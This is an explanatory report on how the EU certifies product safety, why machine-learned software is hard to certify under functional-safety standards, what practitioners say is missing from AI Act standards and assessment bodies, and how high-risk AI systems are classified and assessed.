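# Gaps in Regulation and Standards for Certifying the Safety of AI Systems in Europe

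## How Europe certifies products and why learned software is a hard case

Before a company can sell a medical device, an industrial robot or a car in the European Union, it must show that the product meets the safety requirements of EU law. For some products the maker checks its own work and signs a declaration; others need an examination by an independent body or approval from a public authority. These rules cover the whole product, including any AI inside it. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), in force since August 2024, also regulates AI itself, with its strictest requirements for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, as some kinds of biometric system are, or if it is part of a product covered by one of the product laws in Annex I.

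The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. According to the preamble, this was because the technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule. AI companies therefore still lack much of what they would need to follow the decades-old procedure for showing that a product is safe.

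### What a certificate is about

*Conformity assessment*, a short guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. EU law mostly uses a wider term, conformity assessment, for the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements, which may not involve an independent body. The definition in the European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) also covers persons and organisations. This breadth causes confusion because two certificates can look alike but concern quite different things.

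A product certificate covers a specific product, such as a particular infusion pump design or software version, while a management system certificate covers the company. An auditor examines the company's quality management system, meaning its documented processes for designing, testing and monitoring its products, and checks whether staff follow them. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) from CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, a company with such a system monitors the defined characteristics of its products, aims to prevent nonconformities and audits itself. A hospital can learn from this certificate that its supplier has a way of finding and correcting faults, but not how often the supplier's software misses a tumour.

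Competence is a separate matter. A person can hold a certificate of competence. The equivalent for organisations that assess others, such as test laboratories and certification bodies, is accreditation. To accredit an organisation, a national accreditation body formally confirms that it is competent for a particular kind of work.

Each kind of conformity assessment has its own standard. PJLabs' *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026) lists ISO/IEC 17065 for certifying products, 17021-1 for management systems, 17024 for persons and 17011 for accreditation, so a buyer shown an "AI certificate" can use the standard's number to find out what the assessor examined. A test report is narrower than any of these. UKAS's *Accredited Conformity Assessments* (2022), a leaflet from Britain's accreditation body, describes testing as information about a single object at the time of the test. That limit matters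 far more for software that changes every month than for a steel bolt.

### From the law to the CE marking

The EU used to write technical detail into its product laws, and ended up with some 700 directives on industrial products. *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (European Commission, 2022) describes how the EU then turned to shorter laws under its New Approach, each covering a whole class of hazards, and left the detail to standards. This produced about 27 directives. The Blue Guide is the Commission's handbook to the system and is key to interpreting the rules, though *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (ICAEW, 2022) notes that it is not legally binding.

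In 2008 the EU put the common parts of these laws into a New Legislative Framework. It consists of a regulation on accreditation and a decision with model provisions that lawmakers use in each product law to keep the laws consistent (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The AI Act follows this framework.

A law of this type begins with essential requirements, which state the result a product must achieve but not how to design it. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy but does not specify a percentage.

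Standards supply the detail. Three organisations write European standards: CEN for most products, CENELEC for electrical equipment and ETSI for telecommunications. They often build on the international standards of ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC. When the European Commission wants a standard to support a law, it formally asks them to write one, and the result is called a harmonised standard. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC founded in June 2021, is responsible for the AI standards. The Commission has requested these in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity.

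A harmonised standard has legal effect only once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Products that follow the standard then have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume they meet the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that chooses another technical solution has to explain in more detail in the technical documentation how the product meets the law, according to the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guide for businesses.

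For AI, that second path is difficult. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that without standards every provider (the Act's term for whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name) would have to invent its own proof of adequacy. Every assessor would then have to judge evidence that it could hardly compare with anyone else's. Some laws let the Commission adopt its own technical requirements, called common specifications, when suitable harmonised standards are missing. Across all fields, a standard takes six years to develop on average. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation, which it expects to cut this to four years (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026).

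The framework offers lawmakers a set of assessment routes, called modules, and each product law prescribes one or more of them. Under module A, the manufacturer does all the checking. Under module B, an outside assessor examines a specimen of the design, and a further module covers whether the manufactured products match it. Under module H, the assessor examines the manufacturer's quality management system from design to final inspection, and this legally takes the place of assessing the product itself. Module H1 adds an examination of the design. The Blue Guide advises lawmakers to choose modules in proportion to risk and complexity, with module A for simple products that pose little danger.

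The outside assessor is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments under a given law. It may not advise its clients on the design of the products it assesses. Accreditation is the preferred way for an organisation to prove its competence, but the state can still decline to designate it. The national accreditation bodies act as public authorities and, as the Council of the European Union notes, can suspend or withdraw the accreditation of an assessor that is no longer competent. Notified bodies may certify only in the area of their designation. The EU's guide for businesses warns that some certification bodies go beyond it and issue "voluntary certificates", which have no legal standing as proof of compliance.

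After the assessment, the maker signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking on its sole responsibility, even if a notified body took part. The European Commission calls the marking "a key indicator (but not proof)" of compliance. The marking also does not always show who checked the product. A notified body's number follows the letters CE only if that body was involved in the production phase, so a product whose design a notified body examined under module B can carry the same unnumbered mark as a product that only its maker assessed.

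The product may now circulate throughout the EU, and a member state may restrict it only on evidence that it does not comply. Market surveillance authorities check products already on sale and can act against those that do not comply. The Blue Guide calls the whole system a "quality chain" in which one weak or missing element endangers the rest. For high-risk AI, the amendment of July 2026 identifies two elements as late, the standards and the national framework for conformity assessment.

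### Cars and aircraft

Products that carry the CE marking can go on sale without a public authority's approval, but cars and aircraft need it first. A carmaker needs type approval, in which a national authority approves the design of the vehicle or component, and the maker of an airliner needs a design certificate from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. Authorities also differ in when they get involved. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that in the United States the aviation regulator generally joins early in the development of a safety system, while the road traffic regulator more often joins near the end.

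The AI Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Section A of its Annex I, such as medical devices. For products covered by the laws in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements apply only through those laws. The amendment of July 2026 moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but machines keep their CE marking, so not every product covered by Section B needs an authority's approval.

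The table lists who is responsible in each field and the main standards engineers use. The National Academies name most of these standards. The survey in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) includes DO-178C, for aircraft software, and IEC 61508, which applies across industries.

| Sector | Main EU law | Who assesses or approves | Main standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in general | AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | The provider, or a notified body for some biometric systems | Harmonised standards in preparation at JTC 21 |
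| Medical devices | Regulation (EU) 2017/745; Regulation (EU) 2017/746 for in vitro diagnostics | A notified body, except for most low-risk devices | ISO 14971 (risk management), IEC 62304 (software) |
| Machinery | Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, successor to Directive 2006/42/EC | The maker, or a notified body for certain listed types | IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, with IEC 61508 in the background |
| Aviation | Regulation (EU) 2018/1139; Regulation (EU) No 748/2012 on certificates | EASA for the design of most aircraft | DO-178C (software) |
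| Road vehicles | Regulation (EU) 2018/858 | National type-approval authorities | ISO 26262 (functional safety), alongside binding UN regulations |

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, fit none of these rows. The EU AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises their providers.

### What engineers normally count as evidence

Engineers have long had methods, known as functional safety, for showing that a control or protective system works correctly. Functional safety standards grade safety functions by how reliable they must be. One of these standards, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels (SIL), each with a maximum failure rate. Lohn puts the limits at roughly one failure in 100,000 hours for SIL 1 and one in 100 million hours for SIL 4; the highest aviation level allows about one in a billion hours.

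Engineers do not normally demonstrate such a rate for software by counting failures. According to DO-178C, which Lohn quotes, the likelihood of a software error is not suited to the calculations they use for random hardware faults. Instead, they write down what the software must do, trace each requirement into the code, and review and test the code against it. Confidence comes from the design and development process, but a learned component largely lacks this kind of evidence.

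Lohn gives the example of automatic braking. In conventional software, a designer decides how the car will respond to a given radar signal at a given speed, and reviewers can compare the code with that decision. In a learned system, nobody has made that decision explicitly, and the system arrives at its response in use, after testing and certification are over. Engineers train a network to recognise pedestrians because nobody can describe in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, and for the same reason they have no complete specification to test it against. They have only a large set of labelled examples, and good results on those are informative about other scenes only to the extent that those scenes resemble the examples.

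The behaviour also depends on data as much as on code. Two networks with identical code but different training data will behave differently, and reading the code will not show why. Bisconti and Galisai add that providers often do not control all of their data, because some of it comes from third parties or from open collections with incomplete documentation. Many AI techniques are also random, so the same model can give different outputs for the same input. Engineers can suppress this in a laboratory by fixing the random seeds and software versions, but a product in service rarely runs under those conditions.

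Learned software is also hard to certify for conditions outside its training data. Developers usually test a model on examples held back from training, which almost always come from the same pool as the training examples. In service, the model encounters conditions outside that pool, such as fog, a new hospital scanner or a road sign from another country. In Lohn's experiments, on image classifiers that are now old, performance fell gradually as inputs moved away from the training data, which suggests there is no clear boundary at which to trigger an alarm. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs help where the system can hand over to a human or switch to a safe mode, but a person is less often available to take over as systems become more automated.

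Evidence about one version of a model does not automatically apply to the next. EU product law already has a test for when a modified product counts as new and may need a fresh assessment. One of its three conditions, according to Cooley (2022), is an unforeseen change in the product's original performance, purpose or type. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The 2022 Blue Guide* notes that a similar three-point test covers software changes. Retraining is hard to fit into this test because its purpose is to change performance. A new version may be better on average but worse on some rare input, and the maker can hardly know without repeating much of the evaluation. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to specify in advance which changes a maker can simply monitor and which require a formal reassessment.

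They propose standardising AI by checking whether measured properties, such as an error rate, stay stable under controlled variation, instead of expecting identical outputs. The provider would then assemble the results into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. General AI standards would prescribe the method, and each sector would set its own thresholds, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a medical diagnosis tool. This division of labour seems reasonable, but the proposal relies far more on statistical testing than safety engineers are used to, and such testing is very expensive for rare failures.

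### How long a failure-free test must run

Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate of $p$ per hour. The chance that it runs for $T$ hours without any failure is

$$(1-p)^T \approx e^{-pT}$$

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$ per hour, the tester needs a trial long enough that a machine with a failure rate of $p$ or higher would have at most a 5% chance of finishing it without a failure. For a trial of $T$ hours, setting $e^{-pT} = 0.05$ gives $T = \ln 20 / p$, or about $3/p$ hours without a failure.

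Demonstrating a rate of one failure per million hours, roughly the limit for SIL 2, takes 3 million hours of operation without a failure. One machine would have to run day and night for some 340 years, or 34,000 years for SIL 4. If it fails once during the SIL 2 test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. Even a machine ten times better than the target has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 3 million hours.

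The same calculation applies to a relay, or to any other component that the tester treats as a closed box. Testing before sale cannot on its own establish failure rates this low, and this is a bigger problem for learned components because so little other evidence is available for them. Testing is still useful. Ten machines running for about four months without a failure are enough to rule out, at the same confidence, a rate worse than one failure in 10,000 hours, and developers can fix each failure that does turn up. A safety function that acts only occasionally also needs much less testing. IEC 61508 grades such functions per use, and Lohn gives one failure in 100 uses as the limit for SIL 2, which takes about 300 uses without a failure to demonstrate.

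Running three thousand machines in parallel shortens the wait to six weeks. Designers can also combine components. Lohn notes that the automotive standard, ISO 26262, allows two independent components of level B to replace one of level D, the highest level. By Lohn's approximate rates, this cuts the testing each component needs from 300 million hours to 30 million. But independence is hard to show for two networks that learned from similar data, since the same odd input may cause both to fail.

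The formula also applies only if the test hours resemble the hours of use, so 3 million hours on dry motorways provide very little evidence about safety in snow. Makers can reduce this problem by narrowing the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the system is designed to work in, such as road type, weather or speed. Simulation makes test hours easier to accumulate, but someone must then show that the simulator is realistic enough.

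The system must also stay the same while the hours accumulate. Under a strict count, every retraining resets the total to zero. A manufacturer that updates its model once a month can collect about 730 hours from each machine by running it continuously, so it would need about 4,100 machines to reach 3 million hours before the next update.

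## What practitioners say is missing

Several research groups have asked people who build, sell or certify AI systems, most of them in Europe, what they lack. The complaints fall into five kinds:

- no rule or standard exists for the product;
- a rule exists but gives no criterion that an engineer can measure;
- several rules cover the same product;
- nobody yet has the authority to assess it;
- a standard exists, but it costs too much or the people who need it do not know about it.

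Each kind of problem needs a different remedy. For example, a later deadline gives committees time to finish a missing standard, but it doesn't help a company that has to document the same risk under two laws.

### Too little time and no seat on the committee

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations for *European AI Standards* about the standards that JTC 21 is writing for the AI Act. The organisations included the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. They had between five and about 4,000 staff and worked in fields including medical technology, insurance and law. The paper came out as a preprint in March 2025 and later in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*.

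At that time, the high-risk requirements were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2026. The researchers expected the finished standards around the start of 2026, which would have given companies six to eight months to adapt. Most interviewees called this impractical. They estimated that a single standard takes about twelve months to implement, even with outside help, and gave the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 as an example. JTC 21 was working on about 35 documents.

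The twelve-month figure is rough. OECD's *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the same study, gives six to twelve months per standard. The companies had not seen the final standards, so they were extrapolating from rules they already knew. Some established medical device makers expected to meet the deadline because they already had the documentation and data governance their sector requires. Growth-stage start-ups had been preparing since mid-2023, while younger ones said they could not plan without clear dates and guidance.

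Few of the 23 helped write the standards. Most small and medium-sized companies took part "rarely" or "irregularly" because they lacked staff and knowledge, and several thought the process favoured large corporations. Kilian and colleagues add that large enterprises dominate the committees and that American technology and consulting companies often make up the majority of participants. Companies on the committees can influence the text and learn early what it will require, so they can start their twelve months of preparation before a start-up that first reads the standard on publication.

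### No standard, or none that people know of

*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports on structured one-hour interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom. Twelve worked for companies with more than 1,000 staff. Eleven of the 15 cited a lack of AI-specific standards for trustworthy AI, eight cited a lack of tools for assessing AI systems, and five said they were confused about what the AI Act would mean for them.

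By February 2025, the joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC had published 34 standards and JTC 21 had published ten, according to Kilian and colleagues, so the complaint about standards is overstated if taken literally. Some of the people McCormack and colleagues interviewed may not have known of these standards. The interviewees were mostly specialists in IT security, data analysis and business functions, and none were machine learning engineers. Others wanted something the published standards do not offer. Three said that ISO standards are no longer enough and that AI systems need real-time technical assessment, and two wanted certificates backed by quantitative validation.

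The gap is easier to confirm for individual industries. Kilian and colleagues found that in early 2025 most sectors had no established AI standard of their own. They name two exceptions, ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles and the British standard BS 30440 for healthcare. A standard for aviation was still in development.

Developers who build on other people's models have a related problem, because much of what they would need to document happened before they obtained the model. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 such developers and a survey of another 86. The researchers recruited most of the interviewees through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and selected them for experience with software built on existing models, not for location. They conclude that the main challenge is insufficient guidance from policy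 and regulation.

Their own survey only weakly supports this. Respondents rated their agreement with eleven challenges on a scale from 1 to 5. Difficulty in interpreting safety policy scored 4.01, the third lowest, while poor documentation and a shortage of staff tied for the highest score at 4.26. Most of the scores are too close for the order to mean much, but these developers did not regard missing rules as a bigger problem than missing information about the models they use.

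### Requirements without a measure

One manufacturing company told Kilian and colleagues that it could document its development process clearly but did not know which ways of validating its AI system's performance would be acceptable. Others were unsure what evidence they would need on bias and robustness. They contrasted the AI Act with ISO 27001, which has established procedures for checking that a company meets each requirement.

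The problem is especially hard for explainability. Explainable AI (XAI) methods show why a model produced a given output, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced it most. If such methods were reliable, an assessor could check whether a model's output depends on the tumour or on a label in the corner of the scan. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in explainable AI and certification from Germany, Austria and Switzerland between January and March 2024 about whether this works in practice.

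The experts had used explainability methods successfully to find errors and biases during development, but trusted them much less as evidence for certification. Different methods can explain the same decision differently, and some give results that nobody can reproduce. Almost all thought explainability cannot really be measured, or at least not without user studies. They still repeatedly called for clear requirements, such as specific metrics, because without them companies could not tell whether they meet the AI Act's transparency rules.

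These two positions are hard to reconcile, because if explainability cannot be measured, any metric a committee sets for it will measure something else. Two of the experts similarly argued that standards bodies are badly placed to settle explainability, because it is more a social question than a technical one.

Two experts also pointed to a weakness in certification itself. Assessors check whether the manufacturer's evidence fits the standard and assume the evidence is correct. Evidence from explanation methods can be wrong even if nobody intended to mislead. The manufacturer would either have to guarantee that its explanations are correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or the assessor would have to examine how the manufacturer generated them. Such an examination requires expertise in both AI and explanation methods.

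Another expert described two assumptions that engineers rely on when they test conventional software but that do not hold for a learned model: that one well-chosen input can stand for a whole class of similar inputs, and that a competent programmer does not write code that fails in completely unpredictable ways.

*AI Certification*, by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, summarises the 15 interviews together with an earlier project, published in 2023, with German automotive, finance and food companies. Those companies too wanted clearly defined performance thresholds, along with technical tools and practical instructions.

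The AI Act's standards will probably not set minimum accuracy thresholds. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) expects the standards on accuracy to focus on procedure, such as how to select, measure and document an accuracy metric, and to leave the decisive choices to the provider. Enforcement agencies would judge the result afterwards. The Act also provides for benchmarks and measurement methods, but a benchmark alone does not determine how good a score has to be.

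The manufacturing company above would learn from such standards which steps to follow, but it would still have to justify its own threshold to the authorities.

### Several laws for one product

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews with companies and civil society organisations in September and October 2025, followed by a workshop with 15 participants. Most of the people consulted supported the aims of the AI Act. The companies' objections were about how it fits with the rules they already follow.

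The online bank N26 estimated that the AI Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with one part of MaRisk, the risk management rules for German banks. The medical software company Tiplu said medical device law already implies most of what the Act requires and that only human oversight is really new. It wanted its existing notified body to add the Act's requirements to its checklist so one assessment would cover both laws. SAP noted that a company may have to report a single incident under several EU laws.

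The 90% figure is one bank's estimate and is probably too high. A bank's risk management rules serve mainly to keep the bank sound, whereas the AI Act also protects the person whose loan application the system rejects. Documents with the same title may therefore need different contents, though much of the underlying work, such as recording data sources and testing for errors, would be the same.

Some of the reported problems are conflicts between laws, which are worse than duplication because extra paperwork cannot resolve them. BMW said that the AI Act defines a safety component more broadly than vehicle type approval does, so a part might count as one under the Act but not under the vehicle rules. Under medical device law, a manufacturer needs clinical evidence before affixing the CE marking, but the AI Act appeared to require the marking before the clinical evaluation. The European DIGITAL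 SME Alliance, an association of smaller technology companies, pointed out that testing for discrimination often requires sensitive personal data, which EU data protection law restricts.

In the earlier interviews, a legal technology start-up also told Kilian and colleagues that it struggled to reconcile the logging requirements with professional secrecy rules, which differ between member states. Mobility companies found that nearly all their dynamic systems, including route planning, might count as high-risk. It is unclear whether they read the law correctly, and that uncertainty is part of the complaint.

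### Nobody to assess the product

Tiplu's head of compliance told Hacker and colleagues that "there isn't even a designated body yet for the AI Act". The company did not know how it would be audited, so it could not decide which processes to build now and which to postpone. Other interviewees said that Germany and many other member states had not yet set up supervisory authorities, which also left the interviewees with no one to ask.

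A representative of Empion, an AI company in human resources, described a perverse effect in which companies that take the Act seriously spend money on it, while others ignore it because nobody enforces it. Uncertainty also affects contracts. Tiplu has a language-model tool for writing medical letters, which it does not regard as a medical device. Buyers now ask in tenders for assurances that the product meets all applicable legal requirements "currently and in the future", although no supplier can know what future law will require.

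Companies with experience of medical device law doubted that designating more notified bodies would be enough, and told Kilian and colleagues that they feared long waits and inconsistent decisions. The head of Zana Technologies, a health technology company, similarly told Hacker and colleagues that the existing notified bodies were overworked and too few, so a separate AI review would add a second queue.

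Having an assessor does not guarantee a reliable assessment. Ten of the 15 professionals interviewed by McCormack and colleagues said they had to take outside suppliers' compliance on blind faith. Two said auditors face financial pressure to sign off.

### Standards that are expensive or hard to use

According to Kilian and colleagues, a technical standard typically costs between €100 and €300, so all 35 planned documents would cost between €3,500 and €10,500. In March 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that people must have free access to them. ISO and the IEC, which earn money from their standards, sued the Commission that December to protect their copyright.

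Staff costs matter far more than the purchase price of the standards. AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance personnel, plus 10 to 20% of the founders' or managers' time. One medical technology company put certification alone at more than €200,000, and legal technology companies reported €200,000 to €300,000 a year. Kilian and colleagues think such sums may be reasonable for a provider of high-risk systems but excessive for companies that follow the same standards voluntarily. They expect many companies to follow them voluntarily to reassure customers and limit liability. For a start-up with fewer than 20 employees, the costs are a heavy burden whether compliance is required or voluntary.

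Fresz, Brajovic and Huber report that German companies widely treat the AI Assessment Catalog, a free document from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, as a de facto standard. The catalog can be hard to use. It is about 160 pages long and serves mainly for the final assessment, so it gives developers little help while they are making design decisions. Practitioners were also unsure whether following it would satisfy the AI Act. It is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity.

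Part of the difficulty is inside companies. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, interviewed ten experts, half from industry and half from universities, and then collected 15 responses to an online survey that closed in March 2026. Respondents considered the AI Act highly relevant, but their organisations often had no systematic way to record which obligations apply, pass legal changes on to projects and keep evidence linked to requirements over a product's life. Without such a process, a legal department may learn of a new standard without the engineers ever hearing about it. Survey respondents found AI tools that could do part of this work promising, but had strong concerns about full automation.

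### How far to trust these answers

None of these studies can show how common a complaint is across European industry. The samples are small, and most of the researchers recruited at least some participants through their own contacts. Gao and colleagues approached strangers, but only 13 of the 667 Hugging Face users they contacted came to an interview. People who agree to talk for an hour about AI safety are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. The studies are better evidence that a problem exists, particularly where an interviewee describes a specific conflict between two laws.

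The studies also overlap. Fraunhofer's summary includes the 15 interviews on explainable AI, so they count only once. Kilian co-wrote both the paper on the 23 organisations and the later report with Hacker and Costas, and many of the companies are German. The agreement between that paper and the report on costs and deadlines is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

Some of the researchers have an interest in the outcome. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association, which supported the later report, and runs the AI testing company CertifAI, where Ebel also works. Jäck works for the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm. These interests differ, since AI start-ups benefit from lighter rules and a testing company benefits from mandatory testing. Still, an industry association had an obvious reason to want more time, and Kilian and colleagues recommended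 a postponement. *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, asked for 24 more months.

In interviews with Hacker and colleagues, civil society organisations disputed the case for delay. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, said that economic actors had helped cause the delays and then used them as a reason to reopen the law. He expected enforcement to be lenient at first anyway, because the authorities would lack staff. He argued that a formal moratorium would stop the authorities from pursuing deliberate and very serious violations.

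Self-interest explains some complaints better than others. A company benefits directly from a later deadline or less documentation, but much less obviously from a fixed performance threshold, which its product might fail. The requests for measurable criteria are therefore probably sincere. Five of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed even worried that fines were too low or not effective enough.

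Practitioners can also misjudge risks, so the gaps they report are not a complete list of what safety requires. Gao and colleagues compared the concerns of the developers they surveyed with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms. About half the cases involved a model that was unreliable or not robust, a risk the developers took seriously. But 31% involved irresponsible or unintended use, including excessive reliance on the system's output. Developers rated this category the least important of the survey's eight concerns.

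### What changed in 2026

All the interviews and surveys with known dates took place before the July 2026 amendment. The amendment postponed the high-risk requirements by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by 12 months for products under Section A of Annex I, less than Bitkom had wanted. The table compares the five complaints with the position in December 2026.

| Complaint | Who reported it | Position in December 2026 |
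|---|---|---|
| No rule or standard | McCormack and colleagues; Gao and colleagues | JTC 21 is still preparing standards for the AI Act |
| No measurable criterion | Kilian and colleagues; Fresz and colleagues | Likely to persist, since the standards will probably leave thresholds to providers |
| Overlapping rules | Hacker and colleagues; Kilian and colleagues | Eased for machinery, now in Section B; medical devices remain under both laws |
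| Nobody authorised to assess | Hacker and colleagues | Acknowledged in the amendment, which gives late national authorities as a reason for the delay |
| Costly or unknown standards | Kilian and colleagues; Lai and colleagues | Companies have longer to spread the cost, but the work remains |

The extra time may be shorter in practice than it looks. To have twelve months with a finished standard before the new start date, a provider of an Annex III system would have needed the standard by 2 December 2026, when JTC 21 was still working on some of them. For medical devices and the other products in Section A, the provider would need it by 2 August 2027.

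## How a high-risk AI system is assessed under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system first classifies the system, then builds and documents it to meet the Act's requirements, puts it through conformity assessment, signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking, and monitors the system after sale. Most systems listed in Annex III also need an entry in an EU database.

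The steps are much the same for all providers, except for the assessment. The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants can carry out the assessment alone. The provider of a remote biometric identification system, such as one that searches a stadium's camera images for banned visitors, can do so only if suitable standards exist.

### Which systems are high-risk

Article 6 classifies AI systems as high-risk by use or by product. Annex III lists the uses, in eight areas. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment and remote biometric identification as examples. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act, defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric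 data with a reference database. Annex III excludes biometric verification, such as a phone checking whether a face belongs to its owner.

Some systems with a listed use are not classed as high-risk because they do not materially influence a decision. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) gives narrow procedural tasks as an example, so software that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify for this exemption. The ranking tool does not qualify because it evaluates individual people, which the Act calls profiling, and the exemption never covers profiling. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system, though the amendment of July 2026 shortened the registration.

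AI in products is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by Annex I and the law on that product requires a third-party conformity assessment. The European Union narrowed the term "safety component" in the amendment because the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems used solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control do not count, as long as these uses are unrelated to safety.

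Lifts are among the products in Section A of Annex I. Lift software that assigns cars to floors to shorten waiting times is not a safety component, while software that detects a person in the doorway is. But the amendment kept the second half of the definition, under which a component also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers health or safety. If a fault in the dispatching software could open the doors onto an empty shaft, the software would be a safety component whatever its provider intended. Engineers therefore still have to analyse what happens when a convenience function fails, and the new definition spares them less work than it first appears to.

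A product also no longer meets the second condition if it needs an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as its use of radio spectrum.

Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, criticise the second condition. Under it, a product that its maker may assess alone stays outside the high-risk category even if adding AI makes it more dangerous. Their most serious example is custom-made medical devices, most of which need no third-party assessment even when device law puts them in a high-risk class. The AI Act's high-risk requirements then do not apply to the AI in them. Jacobs and colleagues think lawmakers probably did not intend this, but the amendment did not close the gap.

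### What the provider has to build and document

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system. The table applies them to the two examples. The Act prescribes the log entries and the second person for remote biometric identification. The other details are illustrative.

| Article | Requirement | Applicant-ranking tool | Stadium face identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management over the system's whole life | It may rank older applicants too low | Guards may stop the wrong person |
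| 10 | Relevant and sufficiently representative data | Applications from the occupations and countries where clients hire | Faces of all ages and skin colours, in stadium lighting |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Complete before sale | Complete before sale |
| 12 | Automatic logs | Inputs and ranking for each vacancy | Time of use, database searched, images that matched, and who checked the result |
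| 13 | Instructions for the user | What a score means and which jobs it does not suit | Error rates and the conditions in which they rise |
| 14 | Human oversight | A recruiter can overrule the ranking | Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Hidden text in a CV does not raise its rank | Performance holds up in rain, and outsiders cannot alter the database |

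Article 9 also requires the provider to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance and to test the system against them. The provider chooses the numerical values of these thresholds.

The amendment eases the conflict with data protection law that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance complained about. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, use sensitive personal data such as applicants' ethnicity to test for bias. The amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI. A provider may use such data only if no other data, including synthetic data, would be good enough. It must control and document access to the data and delete it once the bias has been corrected.

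Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system with written procedures, including ones for design control, testing before, during and after development, managing data, handling changes to the AI system and reporting serious incidents. The quality management system must also set out the responsibilities of managers and staff. The amendment lets small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked companies simplify some of these elements. Previously only businesses with fewer than ten staff could do so.

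Annex IV sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation, which include a description of the system and its development, the origin of the data, the test results, the reasons for choosing the performance metrics and a list of the harmonised standards applied. A provider that has not applied any such standards must instead describe in detail how it met the requirements. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to draw up and notified bodies will have to accept.

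Another company may hold some of this information, which worried the developers in the survey by Gao and colleagues. Article 25 requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider will get. Open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. A company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The amendment spelled out these duties and introduced fines for breaching them.

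However, the original provider can easily avoid its duties towards a new provider. They do not apply if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, and many providers will probably add this to their terms.

### Internal control and assessment by a notified body

Article 43 determines who checks compliance. For listed uses other than biometrics, the provider follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI, without an outside body. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring after sale match the documentation. Jacobs and colleagues point out that this check happens only once, since Annex VI does not require anyone to re-examine the quality management system later.

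The applicant-ranking tool takes this route whether or not harmonised standards exist. Without them, its provider has no presumption of conformity and must justify its own solutions, but it can still complete the assessment on its own before 2 December 2027. The Commission can later require assessment by a notified body for such uses. According to *Article 43*, an annotated copy of the amended provision, the Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

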